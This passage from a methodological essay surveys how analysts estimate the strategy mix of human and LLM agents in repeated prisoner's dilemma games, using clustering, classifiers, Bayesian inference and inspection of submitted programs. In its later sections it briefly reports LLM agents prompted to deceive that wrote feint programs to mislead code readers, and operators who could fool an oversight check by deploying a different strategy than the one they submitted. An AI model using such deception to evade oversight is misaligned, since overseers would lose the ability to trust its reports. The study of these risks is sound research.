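A profile that pools many agents hides the strategy mix, just as an overall cooperation rate does. We therefore calculate a profile for each agent and then look for groups of similar agents.

Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this for 1,734 people, using data that Dal Bó and Fréchette had collected from 32 versions of the game. They added the rate of cooperation in the opening round to the usual four rates, so each person became a point in five dimensions. They then grouped the points with k-means clustering, in which the researcher chooses a number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. To minimise the total squared distance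 between the points and their centres, the algorithm assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Because the result can depend on where the centres start, Heller and Tubul ran the algorithm from 300 random starting positions and kept the best result.

With k = 5, the groups resemble familiar strategies, even though the algorithm had no list of strategies to choose from.

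| Group resembles | Share of people | Main departure from that strategy |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 30% | Slightly more cooperation after cooperating in the previous round |
| TFT | 25% | Sometimes repeats its own last action instead of the partner's |
| D-TFT (TFT with an opening defection) | 20% | The same as for TFT |
| GRIM | 20% | Sometimes defects first, and sometimes cooperates after the partner alone defected |
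| ALLC | 5% | Somewhat less cooperation after a defection by either player |

The right-hand column shows departures from the textbook strategies that clustering picks up and a structural estimate would treat as trembles. Heller and Tubul measured how much these departures matter on a scale where 0% means predicting every choice with a coin toss and 100% means predicting it from that person's own cooperation rate after each one-round history. The five groups scored 85%, compared with 78% for five pure strategies with random errors and 81% for all 32 pure memory-one strategies. So people depart from the textbook strategies in systematic ways, although the strategies remain a good first approximation.

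The number of groups, k, is partly a matter of judgement. The total squared distance always falls as k rises, so researchers usually look for an "elbow", beyond which extra groups bring little improvement. Heller and Tubul found it at 5, give or take one, while the likelihood of the data suggested about 4. They chose 5 because the small group resembling ALLC kept appearing at higher values of k and matched a strategy that earlier studies had found. An overseer using this method could easily miss a rare kind of exploitative agent, because a group with 5% of the population has little effect on the total distance and can be absorbed into a larger group.

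Missing histories are a further difficulty. Only 68% of the participants had met all four one-round histories, and Heller and Tubul filled each gap with the person's overall cooperation rate. Suppose a D-TFT player meets only partners who always defect. The player defects in every round and sees only the history DD. Its overall cooperation rate is zero, so filling the gaps with that rate gives it exactly the same profile as an ALLD player. K-means also gives a rate based on two rounds the same weight as one based on two hundred, whereas a likelihood gives more weight to more evidence.

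### Training a classifier on artificial players

A classifier labels each record with a strategy. Researchers can train it on the moves of programs written to follow known strategies. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* applied this approach to language models playing repeated games in FAIRGAME, a software framework that controls the payoffs, prompts and languages.

Much the same team later extended the approach in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026). They generated 10,000 artificial records of ten rounds each, 2,500 each for ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS. All the programs played against a random opponent, with their intended actions either left alone or altered 5% of the time. The team coded each round by its outcome (R, P, T or S) and trained several kinds of classifier.

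They chose a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. It outputs a probability for each of the four strategies. In the main test, with 5% noise, the LSTM identified the right strategy for 98.4% of artificial records, compared with 98.0% for a random forest and 75.6% for logistic regression. An appendix to the same paper gives the LSTM's accuracy as about 94%, as does *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. The task gets harder with more strategies. Going from four to five lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.98 to 0.83.

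Huynh and colleagues then applied the classifier to 1,800 ten-round games played by Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o. The prompts presented the payoffs as penalties to minimise and gave half the agents a cooperative personality and half a selfish one. Of the 3,600 individual records, they kept the 2,914 that received a label with at least 90% confidence, adding labels from fixed rules where the LSTM was unsure. They repeated the study with three small models with publicly available weights, in 30-round games.

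| Label | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | All three | Three small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 29.7% | 33.7% | 23.7% | 29.1% | 20.7% |
| ALLD | 19.4% | 25.2% | 31.7% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| TFT | 25.1% | 16.4% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 42.0% |
| WSLS | 25.8% | 24.8% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 19.3% |

These are shares of records from a designed experiment in which the researchers told half of the agents to be selfish, so the table can't show how common ALLD would be among agents that other people configured.

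Huynh and colleagues' main finding is that the share of ALLD (always defect) fell as the stakes rose. They multiplied every penalty by 0.1, 1 or 10, which doesn't change which action has the higher payoff, and the share fell from about 39% at the lowest stakes to 18% at the highest. For GPT-4o it fell from 49% to 21%, while for Mistral Large it changed by only a few percentage points. The researchers think the models learned to cooperate more when the stakes are higher, both from human text and from training that rewards helpful behaviour. Confusion may explain part of the effect. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese at the lowest stakes, seemed to misread the scale and increase its penalties instead of reducing them. A classifier that uses only moves would give such an agent the same label as a deliberate defector.

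The results for language are less consistent. The table shows the share of ALLD in three sets of games from the paper by Huynh and colleagues.

| Games | Arabic | Vietnamese | Chinese | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier FAIRGAME games, four models, ordinary stakes | 40.5% | 38.6% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Three larger models, three levels of stakes | 30% | 25% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
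| Three small models, six levels of stakes | 34% | 10% | 18% | 14% | 15% |

Arabic has the highest share in every row, but Vietnamese moves from a close second to last. It is too early to say that Vietnamese prompts make language models either defect or cooperate. Testing only in English clearly seems able to miss large differences.

The label for a particular model can change just as much between analyses. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* gives Llama 3.1 405B a WSLS share of 46.5% in its results, but its conclusion describes the same model as frequently using the always-defect strategy (ALLD). Huynh and colleagues' later analysis of the earlier FAIRGAME games gives this model 45.1% ALLD and only 17.8% WSLS. The 46.5% covers only the agent that the prompt named first, but this doesn't explain the difference, because agents in that position were more likely to play ALLD,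 according to an appendix to the same paper.

### Records that fit several strategies

Huynh and colleagues report that 24.4% of their high-confidence records matched more than one strategy. The most common combination was ALLD with TFT (291 records), because a TFT player whose partner always defects also defects from the second round on. Another 202 records showed almost uninterrupted cooperation, which fits ALLC, TFT and WSLS equally well.

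In the published shares, such a record counts once for every strategy it matches, so a record of uninterrupted cooperation adds three labels. The 2,914 records produce 3,828 labels. About 806 of the labels are TFT, and 590 of those come from records that also match another strategy. The other 216 records, 7% of all records, have TFT as their sole label.

We can work out from the published counts what the shares would have been under other rules. The last row uses a separate analysis by Huynh and colleagues. Their hidden Markov model covers all 3,600 records and allows an agent to switch strategies partway through a game.

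| Way of counting | ALLC | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label for every matching strategy (published) | 29% | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| One label per record, split equally among the matches | 34% | 27% | 16% | 23% |
| Only records that match a single strategy | 41% | 26% | 10% | 23% |
| Hidden Markov model, average over the three stakes | 46% | 35% | 9% | 10% |

Huynh and colleagues say that leaving out the ambiguous records, or splitting them equally, changes each share by only a couple of percentage points, but by their own counts TFT's share halves when the ambiguous records are left out. The claim that nearly half of the records show conditional strategies (TFT or WSLS) also depends on the counting rule, because the figure is 19% under the hidden Markov model. The difference between counting methods is even larger for the small models. TFT is the most common label in the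 main analysis, with about 41% at the three stakes that both sets of games share, but its share is less than 3% at each of those stakes in a recount using fixed rules alone.

The effect of low stakes is better supported. In the hidden Markov analysis, ALLD still falls from 48% at the lowest stakes to 28% at the ordinary stakes, though it does not fall further at the highest.

### Correcting the count

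A classifier can label most agents correctly and still give a badly biased estimate of a strategy's share. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents always defect (ALLD). The classifier correctly labels 90% of them, or 90 agents, but also gives the ALLD label to 10% of the other 900, which is another 90. An analyst who counts the labels will report 18% ALLD, almost twice the true share, and half of the agents labelled ALLD will actually use a different strategy.

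If we know both error rates, we can correct the total. Let p be the true share, s the fraction of ALLD agents that the classifier catches, and f the fraction of other agents that it mislabels as ALLD. The share of agents with the label is then

q = sp + f(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f) = (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10.

With more than two strategies, the same correction requires a table of how often the classifier gives each label to followers of each strategy, and a set of equations instead of one. The correction recovers the share but doesn't identify which of the 180 agents are mislabelled. It also magnifies sampling error, in this example raising the standard error from 1.2 percentage points for the raw count to 1.5 for the corrected share.

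The corrected share is reliable only if the error rates are accurate. Suppose the true share of ALLD is 10%, and the formula assumes that the classifier mislabels 10% of the other agents as ALLD. If it actually mislabels 15% of them, it will label 22.5% of the population ALLD, and the correction will give 15.6%. If it mislabels only 5%, the correction will give 4.4%.

This is a serious problem for a classifier tested only on artificial players. The LSTM reached 98.4% accuracy on players facing a random opponent, which is an easy test. If it were as accurate on language models, correcting the counts would hardly matter. But a random opponent quickly produces all four one-round histories, which make the strategies act differently, whereas two language models may cooperate or defect together for a whole game. If the random opponent cooperates half the time, only about seven of the 10,000 artificial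 records should show both players cooperating in every round. Of the language models' records, 7% fit ALLC, TFT and WSLS at once, roughly a hundred times that proportion.

The artificial players also made independent errors at a constant rate. The language models were told that the game would last ten rounds, and in most conditions they defected more in the last two. A model that cooperates for eight rounds and then defects twice isn't following any of the four strategies, so none of the classifier's labels is correct. The 90% confidence threshold doesn't reliably screen out such cases, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a record unlike anything in its training data. Discarding records can also introduce bias. Almost half of the records from Llama 3.1 8B fell below the threshold, and the discarded agents may not have had the same mix of strategies as the rest.

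A better test would measure the classifier's error rates under the conditions in which it will be used. For example, a platform could add agents that run known strategies, let them interact with its ordinary agents, and measure how often the classifier labels them correctly. The opponents would then be realistic, but the test would still not show how the classifier labels agents whose strategy nobody has thought of.

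### Inferring a partner's type during play

Bayesian type inference lets an agent update its view of its partner during a game, when it can't wait for a complete record. The agent starts with a list of possible types and a prior probability for each. Whenever the partner acts, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's probability by the chance that this type would have taken that action.

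Suppose the types are ALLC, ALLD, TFT and GRIM, each with a prior of 25%, and the agent assumes that partners tremble in 10% of rounds. If the partner opens with cooperation, the probability of ALLD drops to 3.6%, and after a second cooperation it drops to 0.4%. The other three types remain equally likely while both sides cooperate. To tell them apart, the agent would have to defect once and then cooperate again. An ALLC partner would keep cooperating, and a TFT partner would retaliate once. A GRIM partner would never cooperate again, so the test can end a profitable relationship.

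The Bayesian program in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments worked with these four types. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10% chance of ending, it grew from two copies to seven, more than any other kind of agent, although it died out when the chance of ending was 75%. Of the four types, only TFT and GRIM were among its programmed opponents. It could still do well because an agent trying to earn points needs only a good reply to its partner's behaviour, and even a wrong guess about the partner's type will often produce one. Estimating the strategy mix, however, requires identifying the types correctly.

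Averaging these posteriors over many partners does not give the mix either, because each one still reflects the prior. We have to use the average as the new prior, recompute the posteriors, and repeat until the shares stop changing, as in the expectation-maximisation algorithm.

If the true type has a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, and the listed types that fit least badly get the probability instead. Suppose a partner cooperates for 20 rounds to win trust and then defects in every round, while our agent keeps cooperating. If our agent considers only the four types above, it will put the probability of GRIM at over 99.9% after five defections. GRIM fits this record with a single mistake, because a GRIM partner that defected by accident in round 21 would keep defecting under its own rule. The agent will be almost certain that its partner is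 a reciprocator that made a mistake, even though the partner planned the defections from the start.

The agent can sometimes detect that its list of types is inadequate by checking how well the best type predicts the moves. If the partner alternates between C and D while our agent always cooperates, each of the four types predicts exactly five of the first ten moves. The posteriors return to 25%, but the partner's moves are about 165 times more probable under coin tosses than under any of the types. This check would find nothing wrong in the betrayal example, because GRIM predicts 24 of the 25 moves.

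Giving a type even a small prior solves the problem for that type. If the true type has a prior of 1% and assigns probability 0.9 to each move the partner makes, while the only other type assigns 0.5, the true type becomes the more likely one after eight moves. Including a type that can represent many strategies, such as a memory-one strategy with unknown probabilities, also works for partners that nobody described in advance, but the agent then needs more rounds to learn those probabilities.

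## Reading the strategy from submitted or written-out programs

The record of an agent's play covers only the situations that arose. But if the agent's strategy exists as a program, we can give a copy of it any history and see what it does next.

Suppose four agents follow ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS and have met only cooperative partners, so their records are identical. If we have their programs, we can add two invented rounds in which the partner defects and then cooperates. ALLC cooperates throughout. The other three defect after the partner's defection, but TFT then returns to cooperation, while GRIM and WSLS keep defecting. If the partner instead defects in both invented rounds, WSLS cooperates next and GRIM does not. These two tests identify all four strategies without the risk of causing a live GRIM partner to defect permanently.

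We can then find the strategy mix by counting. If 300 of 1,000 programs always defect, the share of ALLD among those agents is exactly 30%. We don't need a candidate list, an assumption about trembles or a standard error.

In a ten-round game, a program can face 1,023 different sequences of partner moves before one of its decisions, and a computer can try them all. In a 200-round game the number has more than 60 digits, so we have to choose which sequences to try, or read the code to see which ones matter. Programs that use random numbers have to be run many times on each sequence.

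### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which people submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first attracted 14 entries and the second 63. Every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. TFT, Anatol Rapoport's entry, won both times. The entrants built their programs independently, and Axelrod had all the code, so he knew the exact mix of strategies.

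Axelrod no longer has the code from the first tournament, according to *A new preprint*, a blog post by a maintainer of Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies. The entrants' Fortran programs from the second tournament survive on a university website, but the final code that ran the tournament does not.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got all 63 programs running again with as few changes as possible. Axelrod's report lists only four of the five match lengths, so they worked out the fifth from the published average. They ran the tournament 25,000 times because some programs make random choices. TFT again had the highest average score and won 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, third in the original tournament, won 31%, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.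 Forty of the 63 entries changed rank, most by one to three places.

Among the leaders, Danny Champion's entry moved furthest, from second to twelfth. Champion's program counts the opponent's cooperative moves but never sets the counter to zero, so a count could carry over from one match to the next, depending on the compiler and how the matches were run. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug for their reruns, but even with the complete source code, it is unclear whether the bug affected the original results.

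Champion's entry also shows why a short record may not be enough to identify a strategy. It cooperates for the first ten rounds whatever happens, so in ten-round games, like those that Huynh and colleagues classified, it would be indistinguishable from ALLC. It copies its opponent for the next fifteen rounds. After that, it defects only in reply to a defection by an opponent that has cooperated less than 60% of the time, and even then not always.

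Knight and colleagues then changed the field.

| Field | Cooperation rate | TFT's rank | Rank of Borufsen's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 63 original entries | 75% | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with 1% of moves reversed at random | 65% | Below 10 | 10 |
| The 63 entries and those from a later tournament by Stewart and Plotkin | 73% | 4 | 2 |
| The 63 entries and 209 strategies from the modern library | 63% | Below 16 | 16 |

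Borufsen's entry ranked highest of the original 63 in the last of these tournaments. Automated training produced eleven of the fifteen strategies ahead of it. But when Knight and colleagues added only one to four modern strategies to the original field, TFT still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments, depending on the number added. TFT did well because the original entrants knew it had won the first tournament, and many designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. *A new preprint* concludes that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

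Getting a strategy mix from a complete set of programs also requires classifying each program as TFT, ALLD or another strategy. Some programs don't fit neatly into one category. Borufsen's behaves much like TFT, but it has ways of escaping from mutual defection, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile and, if so, switches to defection. Axelrod avoided classifying entries by using their scores against a few opponents to predict their overall performance. Scores against five opponents explained 98% of the variation in average scores, and 96% when Knight and colleagues refitted the model to their reruns. A platform could test submitted programs against a similar panel, though it would have to choose new opponents as the population changed.

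### Programs written by language models

Language models can write strategies too. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe strategies in prose, then had ChatGPT-4o turn each description into Python code. They checked that the code was safe to run, repaired bugs where the intention was clear, and otherwise replaced the strategy. They used programs partly because language models that choose one move at a time can fail to detect even that an opponent is copying them, and partly because users can inspect and test a program before deploying it.

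Each request specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The default prompt described the game directly. A second version had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and a third presented the dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation, before introducing the game. The researchers collected 25 strategies per attitude for each model and prompt style.

The neutral and cooperative strategies mostly opened with cooperation and then behaved much like TFT, while the aggressive ones typically opened with a defection. The programs also differed in ways that would be hard to detect from moves alone. For example, Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running scores, while ChatGPT-4o's did not.

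Willis and colleagues used a Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a small population, to find out which attitude would spread. Twelve players all play one another, and each draws a new strategy with its assigned attitude before every match. The simulation then copies one player, favouring those with high payoffs, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all twelve have the same attitude.

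In *Not a Monolith*, Francisco León Zúñiga applied the same procedure to models from four Chinese laboratories, with 75 strategies per laboratory and prompt style. He ran each simulation 500 times, compared with 100 in the earlier study. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over with the default prompt. In the noisy games, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with noise |
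|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

If attitude made no difference to payoffs, the aggressive players would take over in 33% of runs from the first starting point and 67% from the second. They nearly always take over less often than that without noise, but more often in several cases with noise. This may be because a player can't be sure whether a defection was deliberate when there is noise, and so has less reason to retaliate.

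The results depend heavily on the starting mix, which the researchers chose, just as Huynh and colleagues chose how many of their agents would be selfish. These experiments can show how a given population might develop, but not how many operators would request aggression.

Turning prose into code could also affect the results. León Zúñiga had GPT-5.4 Mini translate every description, so that differences in coding skill would not look like differences in strategy. He presents this as a correction to earlier work in which each provider's model coded its own strategies, although Willis and colleagues had used ChatGPT-4o for both of their models. To check the effect of the translator, he had DeepSeek V4 recode about a tenth of the strategies. The most common final attitude changed in five of 12 combinations of laboratory and prompt, each time between cooperative and neutral, but the percentages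 changed by only 2.8 points on average, about as much as we would expect from repeating the simulations with the same code. The rate of aggressive takeover never changed by more than four points, which is reassuring, but recoding so few strategies gives little evidence of how much a different translator could matter.

Asking a model for more strategies doesn't necessarily add variety. For each attitude, all 25 Qwen3-Max strategies from the default prompt had cooperation rates in the same tenth of the scale. An analyst who treats them as 25 independent designs could be counting nearly the same rule 25 times.

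### Testing every possible history

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger groups and three other games. In the public goods game, the group's contributions double and everyone gets an equal share. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows more slowly if they take too much. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies in prose for each game, 9,216 in all. Each model then translated its own strategies into code.

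The researchers then measured how every program responds to every possible history of a small game, which no record of play allows. In a game with four players, a program receives only the number of other players who cooperated in each round. That number ranges from 0 to 3, so there are four possibilities per round. Over seven rounds this gives 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories. Because some programs use random numbers, the researchers ran each program 30 times on each history.

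In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated in 68% of cases and its selfish ones in 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, but 39% and 14% for Gemini. Given the same request for a collective attitude, Gemini produced strategies that most resembled a rule that cooperates only if all three other players did so in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that cooperates if at least one did.

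Of the 5,461 histories behind these averages, 4,096 lead up to the seventh and final round, so a program's behaviour in that round accounts for three quarters of its average. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated much more than the other models' selfish strategies in every round except the last, but this barely shows in the averages of 14%, 8% and 9%. In groups made up entirely of selfish strategies, Gemini's still achieved good results in the public goods game, while GPT's came close to the worst possible outcome. To predict what a program will do, we therefore need to know which histories it will meet, which depends on the other agents, as well as how it responds to each history.

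The number of agents that interact also matters. Willis, Zhao and their colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of others with higher payoffs. When the agents played in groups of four, 18% to 56% of the population ended up with the collective attitude, depending on the game. In groups of 64, only 9% to 19% did, and total payoffs were 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best.

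### Strategies without a requested attitude

In the first experiment of *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels, L and R, and asked each model for its opening move and its next move after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, without requesting an attitude or a program. The answers form a memory-one strategy, including responses to situations that the model might rarely meet in play.

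| Model | Cooperates in the first round | After only the partner defected (CD) | After only the model defected (DC) | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | Forgiver, which defects only after CD |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0% | 2% | A partly random WSLS |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 54% | Between WSLS and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 26% | 98% | Generous TFT |

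All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation, and none played ALLD. But the same study suggests that defectors may not be rare, even if nobody deliberately asks for them. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points," Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to ALLD or something very close to it. Llama moved to GRIM, and GPT-5 to a partly random WSLS. A business could easily give its agent such an instruction without thinking of it as aggressive. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" turned all five into defectors, and "Be a saint" led four of them to play ALLC.

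So the number of ALLD strategies among these five models is zero, three or five, depending on one sentence in the instructions. To estimate the mix among deployed agents, we would need to know how often operators write each kind of sentence. We can't learn that by testing the models without instructions.

### Written strategies and actual play

A program written by a language model may not play the way the same model does when it chooses each move itself. The code for TFT compares one stored value, so it can't lose track of a long match the way a model that rereads the match before every move can. Llama 2 seems to have lost track when it drifted back to cooperating with a partner that always defected. In the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, a model could depart at any move from whatever rule it might have written down.

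Results for GPT-4o suggest that the strategy a model writes out could differ greatly from the one it follows when choosing single moves. When Willis, Du and their colleagues asked it for neutral strategies, it mostly wrote programs similar to TFT, which resume cooperation as soon as the partner does. When Pal and colleagues asked it for single moves with the same payoffs, its answers matched GRIM, which never resumes cooperation. An overseer who relied on the written programs would therefore expect that a breakdown in cooperation between two such agents could be repaired, when the single moves suggest it would last. This is not a controlled comparison, because the prompts were different and the versions of the model may have been too.

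Pal and colleagues also had the models play one another for ten rounds. When told that a game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout, as the models' earlier answers had suggested. This only weakly confirms those answers, because these games don't show how the models respond to defection, where their answers had differed most. When the models knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, which no memory-one strategy can do.

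Even the answers to direct questions depend on how much history the question includes. Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation when Pal and colleagues described only the previous round. In a further experiment, they described the previous two rounds, and Claude defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the earlier round. The label Forgiver therefore describes Claude's behaviour only when it sees a single round.

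A more direct test would be to have a model write a strategy, turn the strategy into code, and then ask the same model for its move on each of the 1,023 histories of a ten-round game. The proportion of moves that match the code would measure the gap between the written strategy and the model's play, and the mismatches would show where the gap arises. The gap matters if an agent consults its base model before every transaction, because a strategy it wrote earlier is then only a prediction of what it will do. An agent that writes a pricing script and leaves it running follows the script, so the script is the right thing to inspect.

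### Programs that read each other

If overseers can read the programs, other agents may be able to as well, and this changes which strategies make sense. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's code before it chooses an action. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, even in a single round, and each player earns 3 with Axelrod's payoffs. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by being the only one to change programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

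Invented histories are not enough to test such a program, because its behaviour depends on its opponent's code. If we ran it against a standard set of test programs, it would defect every time and we would label it ALLD, even though copies of it would always cooperate with each other.

An analyst could try to read the code instead. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can do this with 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. From the code alone, each model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing all the names in the code with meaningless strings lowered its accuracy only to 84%. Predictions were less accurate for strategies that use random numbers. Running a deterministic program answers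 this question without error, so reading the code is mainly useful when there are too many relevant histories to try or when the program responds to other programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs for repeated open-source games. After each ten-round game, each agent saw the other's code and could rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. GPT-4o judged that only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. A survey of the strategy mix could therefore become out of date if the agents read it and changed their strategies in response.

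The judge also found that the agents told to deceive were the only ones that often wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead the opponent. These agents didn't earn much more than their opponents, but their programs would be a problem for anyone who judges an agent's strategy by reading its program.

In the Open Strategy Dictator Game, a small online contest, participants describe how their agent behaves in a few paragraphs of prose instead of code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then plays each agent in turn as a "dictator", which reads its own description and another agent's before dividing a sum of money between them. Everyone can see who submitted what, as in Axelrod's tournaments, but a description isn't a complete rule, because the model has to interpret it. The organisers also have to reject entries that try to manipulate the model instead of describing a strategy. Each division is a one-off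 decision, so the contest provides no evidence about retaliation or forgiveness over repeated play.

### Agents whose programs nobody submits

Axelrod's entrants chose to take part and knew that others would study their programs. Operators of commercial agents, by contrast, seldom publish their prompts, and doing so might reveal to counterparties the highest price an agent would pay. Even the operator may not know the agent's strategy. Willis, Zhao and their colleagues simulated users who copy one another, and assumed that a user could pass on the model and the attitude but not the strategy, because the strategy is typically opaque even to the person who deploys the agent.

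Voluntary disclosure could badly bias an estimate of the strategy mix. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 agents reciprocate and 400 always defect, and that half of the reciprocators' operators publish their programs but only a tenth of the defectors' do. Defectors would then account for 40 of the 340 published programs, or 12%, although they make up 40% of all agents. If we knew nothing about the 660 unpublished programs, we could say only that between 4% and 70% of agents were defectors.

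The published programs would still be useful for checking other methods. An analyst could estimate these agents' strategies from their moves alone and compare the estimates with the code. This would measure the errors of SFEM or a classifier on deployed agents, though the errors might differ for agents whose operators did not disclose their programs.

A platform could remove the selection problem by making every operator submit a program. It would then have to make sure that the submitted program made the decisions, for example by running it on the platform's own computers. If operators ran the programs themselves, the platform could only compare their agents' moves with those the submitted code prescribes. An operator could submit TFT, deploy GRIM and pass this check for as long as every partner cooperated.

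## Whether the list of candidates contains the strategies agents use

When nobody submits a program, an analyst who wants population shares has to guess which strategies to look for, and that guess can determine the estimated shares. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two analyses of the same recorded choices in one laboratory game. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 55% of participants played TFT, while Yves Breitmoser estimated in 2015 that 90% played a strategy called semi-grim.

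TFT is a pure strategy, meaning it prescribes one action after each history. Like TFT, a semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection. But when only one player defected in the previous round, a semi-grim player picks an action at random, with the same chance of cooperating whichever player defected. Some economists think a few pure strategies plus occasional errors account for most human play. Others think people randomise, and that researchers who assume pure strategies mistake this randomness for error.

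The label changes how much cooperation we expect from the population. In a version of semi-grim from Breitmoser's work, a player cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after a one-sided defection and 0.1 after mutual defection. In a long enough game, two such players end up cooperating about 26% of the time, compared with 50% for two TFT players who make rare mistakes.

### How a missing strategy disappears

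Suppose a WSLS agent meets a partner that always defects. The agent cooperates, gets the sucker's payoff and switches to defection. It then gets the punishment payoff and switches back. If the candidate list contains only ALLC, ALLD, TFT and GRIM, none of them fits this alternation.

| | Actions over ten rounds | Matches with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The WSLS agent | C D C D C D C D C D | |
| TFT and GRIM | C D D D D D D D D D | 6 |
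| ALLC | C C C C C C C C C C | 5 |
| ALLD | D D D D D D D D D D | 5 |

SFEM will classify this agent as a reciprocator (TFT or GRIM) and attribute its other four actions to a tremble rate of 40%. This mistake is serious for anyone deciding how to treat the agent, because with the payoffs from Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a partner that always defects earns 27 per round against WSLS in a long game but only 17 against TFT.

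A tremble rate of 40% would make an analyst suspicious, but researchers usually estimate one rate for the whole population. If nine other agents meet the same partner and play TFT perfectly, the estimate is 100% reciprocators with a tremble rate of 4%, which looks like an excellent fit.

### Do people randomise?

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments covering 32 versions of the game. They made the comparison favourable to pure strategies by choosing the best-fitting mix of them for each version and by letting players randomise in the opening round and change strategy between supergames. A much simpler model, in which each player uses either ALLD or one of two memory-one strategies whose probabilities can take any value, still fitted significantly better.

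Backhaus and Breitmoser also tried a model with no probabilities to estimate. It had ALLD and two semi-grim types with the probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. One semi-grim type opened with cooperation 90% of the time and the other 30%. For inexperienced participants, this model still fitted significantly better than the best pure strategies, and for experienced participants it fitted slightly better. The researchers conclude that the population consists of defectors, strong cooperators and cautious cooperators, and that the two cooperative types differ mainly in how often they open with cooperation.

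Their argument starts from the average cooperation rates, which were reasonably close to 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 in every experiment where players could see their partner's moves accurately. To explain this with pure strategies, one has to assume that the shares of TFT, GRIM and the rest vary a lot between experiments yet produce nearly the same averages. It is simpler to suppose that individuals behave like the average.

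However, the average would also be 0.3 if 30% of people always forgave a defection and 70% never did. To tell the difference, we need to see the same person in the same situation several times, and one-sided defections are rare. To show how little a few observations reveal, Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, then grouped them by how often they got heads. The clustering algorithm found at least three kinds of people, with heads rates of about 15%, 50% and 85%. They suspect that clustering exaggerates the variety of human strategies in the same way. They interpret the groups that Heller and Tubul found as ALLD and several strategies that are closer to semi-grim than to any pure strategy.

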